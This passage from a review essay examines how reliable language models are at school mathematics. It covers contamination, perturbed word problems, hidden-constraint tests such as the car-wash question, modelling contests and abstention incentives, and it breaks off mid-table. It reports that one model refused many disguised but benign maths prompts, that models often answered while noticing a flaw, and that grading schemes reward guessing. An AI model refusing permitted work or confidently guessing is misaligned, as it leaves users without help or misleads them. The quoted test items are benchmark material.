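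AIME 2024 scores from that period therefore overstated what many models could do. The best models were still very good at new problems. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four contests from 2025. It scored 95.0% on the AIME and 88.3% on HMMT, where the top 1% of human entrants scored 84.4% and 66.8%, respectively. Contamination can't be ruled out, because GPT-5 came out after the contests and 8 of the 30 AIME problems closely resembled problems already online, though these were mostly easy. Having to write a proof seems to have been a bigger obstacle than novelty. On the 2025 IMO, GPT-5 earned only 38% of the points, even though it could pick the best of 32 attempts at each problem.

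Leaks are even less likely to explain later results, such as the perfect scores on the 2026 IMO and GPT-6 Astra's solutions to two Erdős problems, which had no known solutions to leak. Contamination can still inflate a score on an old public test, but it cannot explain most of what frontier models can now do.

### The same problem with new names and numbers

When a model does worse on a new test, some of the drop may come from small differences in difficulty. Altering an existing problem keeps almost everything else constant. But, as Balunović and colleagues note, the altered problem calls for the same line of reasoning, so a model that has memorised the method still has an advantage.

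Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 ways. They gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models from 2024, most of them small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In another version, they also added an irrelevant clause to each problem. The table gives accuracy for six of the models.

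| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions lowered the three small models' scores by 6 to 12 points, but GPT-4o's score barely fell and o1-mini's rose. Across the models, changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead try to replicate the reasoning steps in their training data.

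Critics replied that much of the evidence could be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found it striking that a model's score varied between sets of 100 problems that differed only in names and numbers. But *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) showed that such variation is to be expected. If a model has a 95% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 2.2 points, compared with the 1.9 points observed for GPT-4o.

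The average drop is also less certain than it looks. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open-weight models, allowing for some templates being harder than others, and found a statistically significant change in only 8. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found significant changes in nearly every model they checked, but their test treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact. They accept that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, but point out that 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals than on a typical altered set. However, all the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be a little easier, every model would score lower on the altered sets.

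Some evidence suggests that the original questions were easier because they used smaller numbers. In one template, about a child's toys, the original total was 62, but the altered versions used totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers like those in the original, and 82.1% of the time with the template's larger numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although it comes from a single template. The same change made a difference of only 0.8 points for Llama-3-8B, a larger model.

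Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that arithmetic did not cause the drop in scores on the altered problems, since two of their models could add four-digit numbers almost perfectly. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the altered problems contained larger numbers, and when they adjusted for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Number size also stopped mattering when the models wrote a short program to do the calculation. Memorised patterns alone could explain the drop in only two models.

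A wrong answer is just as bad for a child whether the model's arithmetic or its reasoning failed, but the two failures need different fixes. A calculator prevents arithmetic mistakes but doesn't help a model that has memorised the wrong method. The language of the question may matter too. MGSM-Pro, a benchmark described on Mila's page for Kosei Uemura, varies names, digits and irrelevant context in nine languages. Models did much worse when the digits changed in many of the languages that have little training data.

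A small edit to a problem can also make the original method stop working. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and made two edited versions of each, one that can be solved by the original method and one that needs a different, harder method. One original problem has ten people sitting around a table and asks for the probability that three people chosen at random are in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the harder version, the three people give presentations in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still be in consecutive seats, but now with the second presenter in the middle, which happens in a third of those cases, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, sometimes by reducing it to the original problem and answering 1/12.

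OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% after the simple edits and 78.5% after the hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. All 18 models did worse on the hard edits than on the originals, but the hard edits were meant to require more difficult mathematics, so the drop does not measure robustness alone. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% to memorisation, such as applying the original method where it no longer worked.

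The results of MetaMath-13B, a weaker model, show heavy memorisation. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5% of those from the test set. When Huang and colleagues made simple edits to the training problems, its score fell to 7%. On the same three sets, o1-mini scored 94%, 95% and 93%.

These studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on AIME problems disguised in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some disguises reversed the order of the words or alternated the words of two problems, and the prompts explained how to recover the original text. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly coped, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the prompts. Accuracy fell by an average of 54% for the worst of the five open-weight models.

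Few students will type a question backwards, so this is closer to a stress test than a forecast. In a second experiment, which is more like a homework session, Golikov and colleagues put several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open-weight models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, while the frontier models held up better. A school that runs a small open-weight model to save money may therefore find it less robust than the leading models' results suggest.

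### Irrelevant and misleading additions

The largest drops in the *GSM-Symbolic* results came from adding an irrelevant clause. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by nearly 32 points on problems like this, although changing the names and numbers had barely affected it.

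One could defend o1-mini's answer, because people usually mention a detail when it matters, and a reader might guess that small kiwis don't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this defence on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with irrelevant clauses, so the new study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 similar ones. The models' accuracy again dropped sharply. GPT-5.5 then judged which added clauses were truly irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. On those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from no drop.

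This is good evidence that extra numbers do not always mislead current models. It is weaker evidence that ambiguity caused the original drop, because the filter was very strict and an AI model applied it. The filter removed a clause saying that items "last month" were on sale for €12 each, even though an old sale price has no bearing on what something costs now. If AI models tend to misread the same clauses, removing those that GPT-5.5 found ambiguous would also remove those that other models get wrong. A second audit, by Claude Opus 4.6, kept 36% of the problems, compared with 12% in the first, and the two auditors often disagreed about borderline cases. The drop was indistinguishable from zero under both audits, which makes the result more convincing.

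Some of the original failures were plain mistakes. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at current prices, and the solver must work out what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The total is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

Students can also mislead a model by showing it their own mistakes. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted an arithmetic error in a partly worked solution and had models continue from there. Accuracy fell by 18% on average and by up to 58% for small models, but by only 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for a large Qwen model. GPT-4o mini carried the wrong number through to the end without flagging it.

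### What an average score hides

Suppose a model answers 95% of altered problems correctly, and each problem comes in ten versions. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all ten versions of a problem right is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. If its errors always fall on the same problems, it gets all ten versions right for 95% of problems and all ten wrong for the other 5%. Average accuracy is 95% in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Asking again helps a student only when errors are independent, because conflicting answers can then alert the student to a mistake.

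Even a very accurate model will make mistakes in a busy classroom. If 30 students each ask ten questions and the model is 99% accurate, they will get about three wrong answers among the 300. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole class gets through without a wrong answer is only about 5%. If instead all the students ask the same ten questions, and the model either always or never fails on a given question, there is about a 90% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 10% chance that all 30 students get at least one. The expected number of wrong answers is still three. A teacher is more likely to notice an error that appears in 30 notebooks than in one, but more children will have learned it.

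Telling these cases apart requires scoring each problem across its versions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a test designed for this. It takes the 100 problems used in *GSM-Symbolic*, alters them in seven ways at five levels of severity, and records how often each model fails and in what way.

### The case that robustness comes with competence

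*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against treating robustness as a separate concern. It argues that researchers have made models look fragile by testing robustness mainly on difficult tasks, and that a question that is easy for a model should be easy however someone words it.

One study tested nine open-weight models on six datasets, ranging from IMDB film reviews, which the models had to classify as positive or negative, to graduate-level science questions. It took 100 questions from each dataset and asked each one in 24 ways, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise in the text and two settings for how much the model's answers vary by chance. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

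Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across models and datasets. Some link is inevitable, since a model that is always right is also always consistent, but the models were much more consistent than their accuracy alone would make them. On IMDB, where they were 95% to 97% accurate, they would have answered only 33% to 54% of the questions consistently if their errors had been independent. The actual figure was 81% to 94%, because each model's errors mostly fell on the same questions, as in the second version of the ten-variant example. A separate set of table-reading tests, with different models and a different measure of robustness, showed a similar link (a correlation of 0.91).

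Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models will become robust on each task as they master it, that researchers may not need to put so much effort into measuring robustness, and that models are already reliable enough to use on older, easier tasks. The results for GPT-4o and o1-mini on problems with new names and numbers fit this conclusion, as do the results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on disguised AIME problems.

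However, their data show that near the ceiling, accuracy is a poor guide to which model is more robust. On IMDB, models within two points of each other in accuracy differed by up to 13 points in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two OpenAI open-weight models were within a point of each other in accuracy, but one was consistent on 78% of questions and the other on 56%. A buyer choosing between two models with near-perfect scores would need to measure consistency separately.

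A model can also be consistently wrong. In one of the table-reading tests, a small Llama model with 4% accuracy had the highest robustness score of any model, because it was wrong almost every time, whatever the format. A robustness score is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy, though this doesn't undermine the results on easy tasks, where most answers are correct.

The study's scope is narrower than its title suggests. None of the six datasets is a mathematics test, the models were all open-weight, and the alterations were mild. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say that their conclusions may not extend to stronger alterations or changes in meaning. Frontier models can react very differently to such changes. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports on a test in which models predict what a short computer program will do. When researchers changed the program's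 input, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 19.5 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose slightly. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) reports that AI agents with higher accuracy on undisturbed scientific tasks sometimes lost more when researchers tampered with the tasks. Altering the data and statistical evidence lowered all eight models' accuracy by 34 to 53 points, but the models still worked through the steps almost as before.

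These findings greatly weaken premise 5 for mild changes. A near-perfect score on GSM8K is good evidence that a frontier model will also solve similar problems with different names, numbers or wording, so the worksheet teacher can rely on it. The score is much weaker evidence of how well a model works from a child's faulty solution, since a planted error reduced accuracy even for GPT-5.2.

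## Modelling: making sense of the situation behind a word problem

The altered problems in robustness tests still supply every number needed to reach the right answer. Outside a textbook, someone first has to work out which calculation fits the situation. The researchers who warn against overestimating classroom readiness think that language models skip this step, and conclude that the models solve word problems without making sense of them.

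### From a text to an equation and back

Steve buys four planks, each 2.5 m long. How many 1 m planks can he saw from them? Strohmaier and colleagues draw on an account from mathematics education in which a careful solver first forms a situation model, a mental picture of what the text describes. Here, the picture includes a saw and four separate planks. The solver then turns it into a mathematical model. Each plank yields two 1 m pieces, so four planks yield 4 × 2 = 8. Finally, the solver checks the result against the situation. Four half-metre offcuts remain, but Steve can't usefully join them into longer planks, so the answer is still 8.

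In a quicker approach, which researchers call direct translation, the solver goes straight from the numbers and keywords to an equation, here 4 × 2.5 ÷ 1 = 10, without picturing the situation. The arithmetic is correct, and 10 would be the right answer if the problem were about water. Four 2.5-litre containers of water fill ten 1-litre bottles because the water left in each container can be combined, unlike the leftover pieces of wood.

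The water version is a standard problem, since arithmetic on the given numbers solves it. The planks version is a problematic problem, which solvers get wrong unless they consider the real situation. Direct translation works on standard problems, so a test made up of them can't show whether a solver pictures the situation.

The best-known problematic problem has no answer. In 1980, a French institute for research on mathematics teaching told children that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Of the first- and second-graders, 78% combined the numbers into an answer, such as 26 + 10 = 36. They may not have believed their answers. Students can know that an answer is senseless and still give it, because they have learned that mathematics problems call for a number. A senseless answer may therefore come from a missing situation model or from a guess about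 what the person asking wants, and the same ambiguity applies to chatbots.

### The problems that researchers give to models

To find out which problems AI research relies on, Strohmaier and colleagues searched for papers up to 2024 that measured how well language models do mathematics. They found 1,061 and, after screening, kept 213 that used word problems with a real-world setting. These studies used 84 problem sets, but 146 of the studies used GSM8K and 64 used SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. The popular sets contain mostly standard problems. Only three of the 213 studies used classic tasks that educators had designed to probe how people solve word problems.

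Direct translation can solve many of the problems in such sets. When researchers deleted the question from each problem in two older sets, AI models of the time still answered 60% to 80% of them correctly. Later attempts to make GSM8K harder mostly didn't address this weakness. They used larger numbers, chained together up to ten unrelated problems, or placed the numbers in long descriptions. A few did test whether models understood the situation. In a problem from one of these sets, a boy cuts a cake into 4 pieces, one friend eats 3 and another eats 2, and the model has to say how many are left. GPT-4o scored 64% on that set.

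### Five models and 287 problems

For its own experiment, the team took 100 random problems each from GSM8K and SVAMP, 48 from mathematics education, and 39 classical problematic problems from studies published between 1980 and 1997. The mathematics education set includes 20 items from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, and 20 new problems that use the same mathematics in other settings, in case the models had trained on the originals. Five OpenAI models attempted every problem five times, producing 7,175 answers. The team told the models only that they were solving a mathematical word problem.

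The first author read each answer and recorded whether it was wrong, solved the problem with the given numbers, noticed something odd but calculated anyway, addressed the real situation, or declined. What counted as acceptable depended on the type of problem:

- **Standard** (213 problems): a correct solution.
- **Contextual** (27), such as the planks: an answer that addresses the situation.
- **Weird** (20), such as a count of female unicorns in Scotland: anything except a wrong answer.
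- **Non-sensical** (27), such as the captain's age: declining, or repairing the problem with a stated assumption.

The table gives the share of acceptable answers.

| Problem set | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 78.6% | 93.2% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 92.4% |
| GSM8K | 82.6% | 95.0% | 96.8% | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| Mathematics education | 79.2% | 84.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 97.9% |
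| Classical problematic problems | 51.3% | 56.9% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

In each of five rounds, all 213 of o3's solutions to standard problems were correct. The model also answered every PISA item correctly, while 15-year-olds average 41% on those items. On contextual problems, 85% of o3's answers addressed the situation, compared with 47% of GPT-3.5-turbo's.

Nonsensical problems were harder. All five models declined to answer about a third of the time, mostly on questions like the captain's age, where the numbers are plainly irrelevant to the question. When the flaw was subtler, the models often answered anyway. On these problems, o3 calculated an answer without comment in 29% of cases and pointed out the flaw but still calculated an answer in another 16%. Elsewhere, it calculated someone's savings over a harvest season of 1,181 weeks, almost 23 years, without questioning the length.

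In one contextual problem, a man wants to stretch a rope between two poles 12 m apart and has only pieces 1.5 m long. Dividing gives 8 pieces, but tying knots uses up rope. The five models made 25 attempts in total, and only one, by GPT-5, produced an acceptable answer.

On GSM8K, the last few points o3 missed all came from one narrow kind of problem rather than from random slips across the test. Seven of its 500 answers were unacceptable, and since it solved every standard problem every time, all seven must have come from the five items that turned out to be contextual or weird. By the same reasoning, all 42 of its unacceptable SVAMP answers came from the 26 items that were weird or non-sensical. Nobody had meant those items to be tricky, and the research team had expected the whole set to be standard. SVAMP's answer key has a number for each of them, so the usual automatic grading can reward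 answers that a careful reader would reject.

### What the experiment shows about sense-making

Strohmaier and colleagues base part of their conclusion on how language models work. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. On their account, a model completes "three plus two is" with "five" because those words usually occur together, not because it has added anything. It processes a word problem as a string of tokens too, so it translates the problem directly into a solution without building a situation model.

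The conclusion doesn't follow from this description. The model was trained to predict the next token and produces its output that way, but this doesn't show how it arrives at each prediction. Someone trying to predict the next word of a story about sawing planks would do better by keeping track of the planks. A language model might do the same, or it might get by with shallower patterns. These models run every token through many internal layers, which researchers can examine. The experiment did not look at them, and the paper wrongly claims that the output itself is the process and that there is no hidden layer to analyse.

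The experiment's own results also pose a problem for the argument. GPT-3.5-turbo and o3 both produce text one token at a time, yet o3 addressed the situation almost twice as often on contextual problems, so something other than this basic mechanism must account for the difference. The reason may be that o3 works through intermediate steps before it answers. The paper acknowledges that these steps make the process more like a human's, but argues that there is still no situation model behind them.

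A second explanation in the paper is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the mechanism. Models practise on large sets of standard problems with one numerical answer each, and very few of those problems reward questioning the premise or refusing to answer. Children who answer 36 to the captain problem have practised on similar problems. *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (2024) also found that older models, when given newly written word problems, showed human-like biases in understanding the text and planning a solution, but not in doing the arithmetic.

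These AI models were much less reliable when the obvious calculation didn't fit the situation, and their mistakes look like those of students who take the shortcut. People who have a situation model make the same mistakes, so the errors don't show that the AI models lack one. An AI model may also answer the captain problem correctly without a situation model, because the problem has been in print since 1980 and the AI may have learned the expected response.

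Details of the set-up could have affected the scores. Telling a model that it is solving a mathematical word problem encourages it to follow classroom conventions, under which a numerical answer is usually acceptable. The team chose this wording because students would know this much about their homework. The result is therefore relevant to schools, but it may not hold for someone who is actually buying planks. The team also set GPT-5 to keep its answers short, which could have cut remarks about an unrealistic premise.

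The classical set is also small, with 39 problems and five attempts at each. GPT-5's 80.0% is 156 acceptable answers and o3's 79.5% is 155, so in this set the finding that GPT-5 brought no real improvement rests on a difference of one answer. The gap between 98% on GSM8K and 80% here is much too large to dismiss as a matter of one or two answers. The second rater coded 8% of the answers and mostly agreed with the first author (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but borderline cases still depended on one reader's view of what counts as addressing a problem.

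Strohmaier and colleagues think it very likely that training or prompting models to check the real situation would raise the models' scores. If a sentence in the prompt were enough to fix the fault, it would be more accurate to say that models don't check the situation unless asked than that they "don't make sense" of it.

### The car wash and other hidden constraints

In February 2026, six months after the newest model in the experiment came out, a simpler question became popular as a test of the same weakness. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a Mastodon post. The user wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model ten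 times, and only five of the 53 answered correctly all ten times.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a correct answer is ambiguous too. A model may say "drive" because it has recognised that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to recommend driving. To tell which, they change one fact so that the hidden constraint disappears. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card should walk, so a model that still says "drive" wasn't responding to the constraint.

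They wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios on this plan, with the two versions in each pair differing by at most a few words. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. Human raters confirmed that the edit reversed the sensible choice. Ten models then chose between two options seven times for each version. The table shows results for five of the models, with the difference calculated from unrounded figures. A model that tracked the constraint perfectly would score 1.00 in the last column, and one that ignored it would score 0.

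| Model | Respects the constraint when it applies | Acts as if it applies when it doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The best model matched the human raters, though the raters' score is somewhat inflated because their ratings also decided which scenarios to keep. Most models erred more often by applying constraints that didn't exist than by missing real ones. The exception was car-wash problems, in which an object has to be at the destination. GPT-5.4's answers met this constraint only 47% of the time.

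By this criterion, the experiment on word problems had a partial safeguard, because a model that suspected a trick everywhere would have done badly on the standard problems, and o3 got all of them right. A stricter version would pair every problem about planks with one about a container of water.

Li and colleagues also examined what determines the choice between walking and driving in seven openly available models. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 m to 100 km and measured how strongly each model favoured walking, then repeated the test for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. If a model had accounted for the fact that the car must be at the car wash, distance should not have affected its choice, but it did in all seven. The preference for walking faded with distance along a similar curve for both errands, and the car wash only shifted the curve towards driving.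 GPT-OSS-120B answered the original question correctly, but it barely preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 m away.

This is better evidence for the direct-translation view than the argument from tokens, because it shows that a surface number influenced the decision when it should have been irrelevant. But the method made the models answer without reasoning first, and none of the seven was a frontier model. The result may describe a first reaction that a stronger model would correct after some thought.

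*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a third, deliberately harsh test made up of 1,145 requests that look like planning problems but can't work, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 m under water. Each includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, GPT-5.5 managed 45.5%, and the weakest model 8.8%. Models failed more often on requests with more numbers. The team kept items partly because a strong model had failed on them, so these percentages don't measure how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

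In many failures, the model identified the problem but went along with the request anyway. This happened in 21.7% of GPT-5.5's answers. The researchers took such cases from four other models and tested each model on its own cases again, either stating the flaw or asking only about the relevant fact, without the task. More than 90% of the new answers were correct. The researchers conclude that the models have the necessary common sense but that the task suppresses it. That is plausible for these cases, though hardly surprising, since each model had already mentioned the flaw the first time. The follow-up left out the cases in which a model never identified anything wrong, where the knowledge might actually be missing. Such cases made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers.

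### Whether prompting fixes it

Some results support the expectation that a better prompt would help. Wu, Xue and colleagues tried three prompts on requests like the slotted-spoon one, and all three led two models to avoid many more traps. The most effective prompt told the model to check first whether the task was feasible. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly 100 times out of 100 when a short prompt imposed a fixed sequence of reasoning steps.

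The same prompt did far worse when placed within the long instructions of a commercial product. The model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one version of those instructions and 6 of 20 with another. A fix that works on the bare model may therefore not work in the product a school buys.

If every problem in a test has a hidden constraint, the results also can't show whether a prompt has made a model better at spotting such constraints or just more likely to suspect them everywhere. Li and colleagues could check this because half of their scenarios had no hidden constraint. They tried three prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement, a gain of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for success did not change its detection of real constraints but raised its rate of false alarms by 5 points. A tutor with that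 prompt might also question word problems that have no hidden constraint.

### How far newer models have caught up

SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about space, time and social situations, has tracked models over a longer period. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes 213 questions with six options each, which every model answers five times. GPT-5, the newest model in the word-problem experiment, scored 56.7% on an earlier SimpleBench leaderboard. Doroshenko recorded that Claude Fable had reached 81.9% by June 2026, and Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) gives 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

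The human average is 83.7%, but it comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each. On 225 answers, sampling error alone is about 2.5 points, so Claude Fable 5.1, which leads by 2.9 points, is level with these people rather than clearly ahead. The standard SimpleBench prompt also tells the model that it always picks the most realistic answer. The word-problem experiment gave no such hint, and a child using the model for homework wouldn't either. Even so, scores rose by 30 points in about a year, so we can't assume that today's models would still score around 80% on the classical problems.

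Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly misses one GSM8K question, which is accidentally something of a trick question and which people get wrong too. The essay compares this error and the car-wash mistake to human cognitive biases, in which people go wrong by not thinking carefully enough. Such examples are getting harder to find, and the author suspects they matter little in practice, because a model that makes one of these mistakes during a larger piece of work will probably catch it.

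That is a reasonable guess about long projects, where a wrong assumption tends to cause trouble later. It is less reassuring for a single homework question, because the child reads the answer and moves on, and nothing afterwards would reveal that Steve is two planks short.

### Open-ended modelling problems

Word problems test modelling on a small scale. Teams in modelling contests for university students get several days to work on a loosely described real problem. They must choose their own assumptions, build a model, compute results and defend a recommendation. Benchmarks based on these contests address the complaint that AI research neglects modelling, but they are hard to grade because different assumptions can lead to different good answers.

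The early modelling benchmarks used one language model to grade another's reports. MM-Bench, from 2025, contains 111 contest problems set since 2000. According to *Sci-Mind* (2026), each report earns 1 to 10 points for each of four qualities, such as rigour and practicality. *How Far Are We?* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of grading with the judgement of three students who had won medals in modelling contests. Agreement was 0.012 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most reports received 6.5 to 8.5 points, including some with clear defects.

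Their alternative splits each problem into subtasks and gives the grader a checklist for every stage of the work. Agreement with the medallists rose to 0.673. Part of this increase came from the study's design, because the medallists scored the reports with the same checklists, but a general rubric that barely agrees with experts is still of little use.

They applied the checklists to reports on 97 problems from a Chinese postgraduate contest. The models did best at identifying and formulating the problem, coming close to expert level. They typically scored 4 to 6 out of 10 for making assumptions and for building and solving the model, and only 2 to 3 for writing code and analysing results. Common faults were unchecked assumptions, solutions without enough detail to verify, and programs that didn't run. Larger models in the same family understood the problems better but did hardly any better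 at the later stages.

This is nearly the reverse of the diagnosis from word problems, where the models calculated flawlessly but were suspected of misunderstanding the situation. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A contest problem describes the situation over several pages and makes clear that it matters, whereas the planks problem looks like routine arithmetic. In both cases, the models did not check their results against reality. However, the models were fairly old, and the strongest included OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2.

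*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests current models on 18 contest problems from 2023 to 2025, adapted so that a program can grade the answers. The model gets the contest's data files and can write and run code for up to four hours, without internet access. It submits its final numbers, and the program compares them with those in 94 prize-winning student papers. A model never loses points for beating a paper's result, and an answer that breaks a stated physical limit scores zero.

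GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 63.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 59.8% at about a hundredth of the cost. GPT-6 Astra averaged 82.9% on the problems from a Chinese contest, which mostly have well-defined engineering answers, but only 46.2% on those from an international contest, which are more open-ended.

The winning papers disagree with each other, so even one of them could score well below 100% if the program graded it against the rest. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that the model is 65% as good as a prize-winning team. On a problem about momentum in tennis, 10 of 11 winning papers concluded that momentum is real. A model that agrees with the eleventh, which also won a top award, scores 9%. Many other low scores come from mismatched units or scales. For example, an index of fish numbers is near 1,080 in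 some papers but on a scale from 0 to 1 in the models' answers.

The physical limits show more directly whether a model checks its answer against the situation. Seven answers broke a limit, mostly on a problem about designing a field of mirrors for a solar power plant. Some designs produced less than the required 60 megawatts, and others placed a mirror below the minimum height of 2 metres. Another problem asks how fast the head of a dragon-dance line can go through a turn if no part of the line may exceed 2 metres per second. The prize-winning paper used as the reference broke this limit, so graders marked down the models' answers, which respected it, until an audit found the error.

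## Reflection: noticing a flawed question or a doubtful answer

The solar-plant problem stated its limits, so a model could check its design against them. Many questions are flawed in ways that nothing in the text announces. A number is missing, or the claim that the user wants proved is false. Researchers can't grade what a model notices, but they can grade what it writes, so they measure reflection by four kinds of behaviour:

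- Declining an unanswerable question. James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, and the problem asks how many metres he runs in a week without giving the length of a sprint. A good response points out the gap or asks for the length.
- Challenging a false premise. A student asks for help proving that 51 is prime, and a good response points out that 51 is 3 × 17.
- Finding an error in one's own work. A solver gets 105 for the average of 60, 70 and 80, then realises that an average can't be higher than the highest score.
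- Stating confidence that matches accuracy, which statisticians call calibration. If a student is "90% sure" of each of 20 answers, about 18 should be right.

### Why guessing pays

Ordinary benchmarks don't measure whether a model notices a flawed question or doubts its own answer. Every item is supposed to have an answer, so a model loses nothing by never questioning a problem, and it can lose points if it does, because a refusal scores the same as an error. When GPT-5 asked for the figure missing from an Omni-MATH problem, the grader marked it wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it checked, including Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH, give no credit for "I don't know".

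Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing gains 0.2 points on average and declining gains nothing. If the test also deducts a point for each error, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so declining is better. With a penalty of L points and a probability p of being right, guessing averages p − (1 − p)L points. This is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine. With no penalty, guessing is better than declining whenever there is any chance of being right. Some exams for people, such as earlier versions of the American SAT, deducted points for wrong answers.

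Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, demonstrated the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They had each of four models answer every question twice and decline if the two answers were inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would therefore place the cautious version lower, even though it made about a third as many errors. The same happened with GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

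A developer who chooses between versions of a model by accuracy will tend to pick the one that guesses. It is less clear how much of the guessing in today's models comes from such choices, since developers also train models to avoid making things up.

### Problems with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, turned ordinary problems into unanswerable ones. They define a problem as missing a premise if it has exactly one answer when complete but none or several once the premise is removed. They deleted one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and checked by hand that the results were unsolvable. They also deleted a premise from each of 58 competition problems in MATH-500. For an easier set, they paired 300 SVAMP stories with questions from other stories. For example, a story about Paco's cookies ends with a question about how many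 pencils "she" has.

GPT-4o then judged whether each response identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information. The table shows how often six of the models did so.

| Model | Mismatched question (SVAMP) | Number missing (GSM8K) | Premise missing (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
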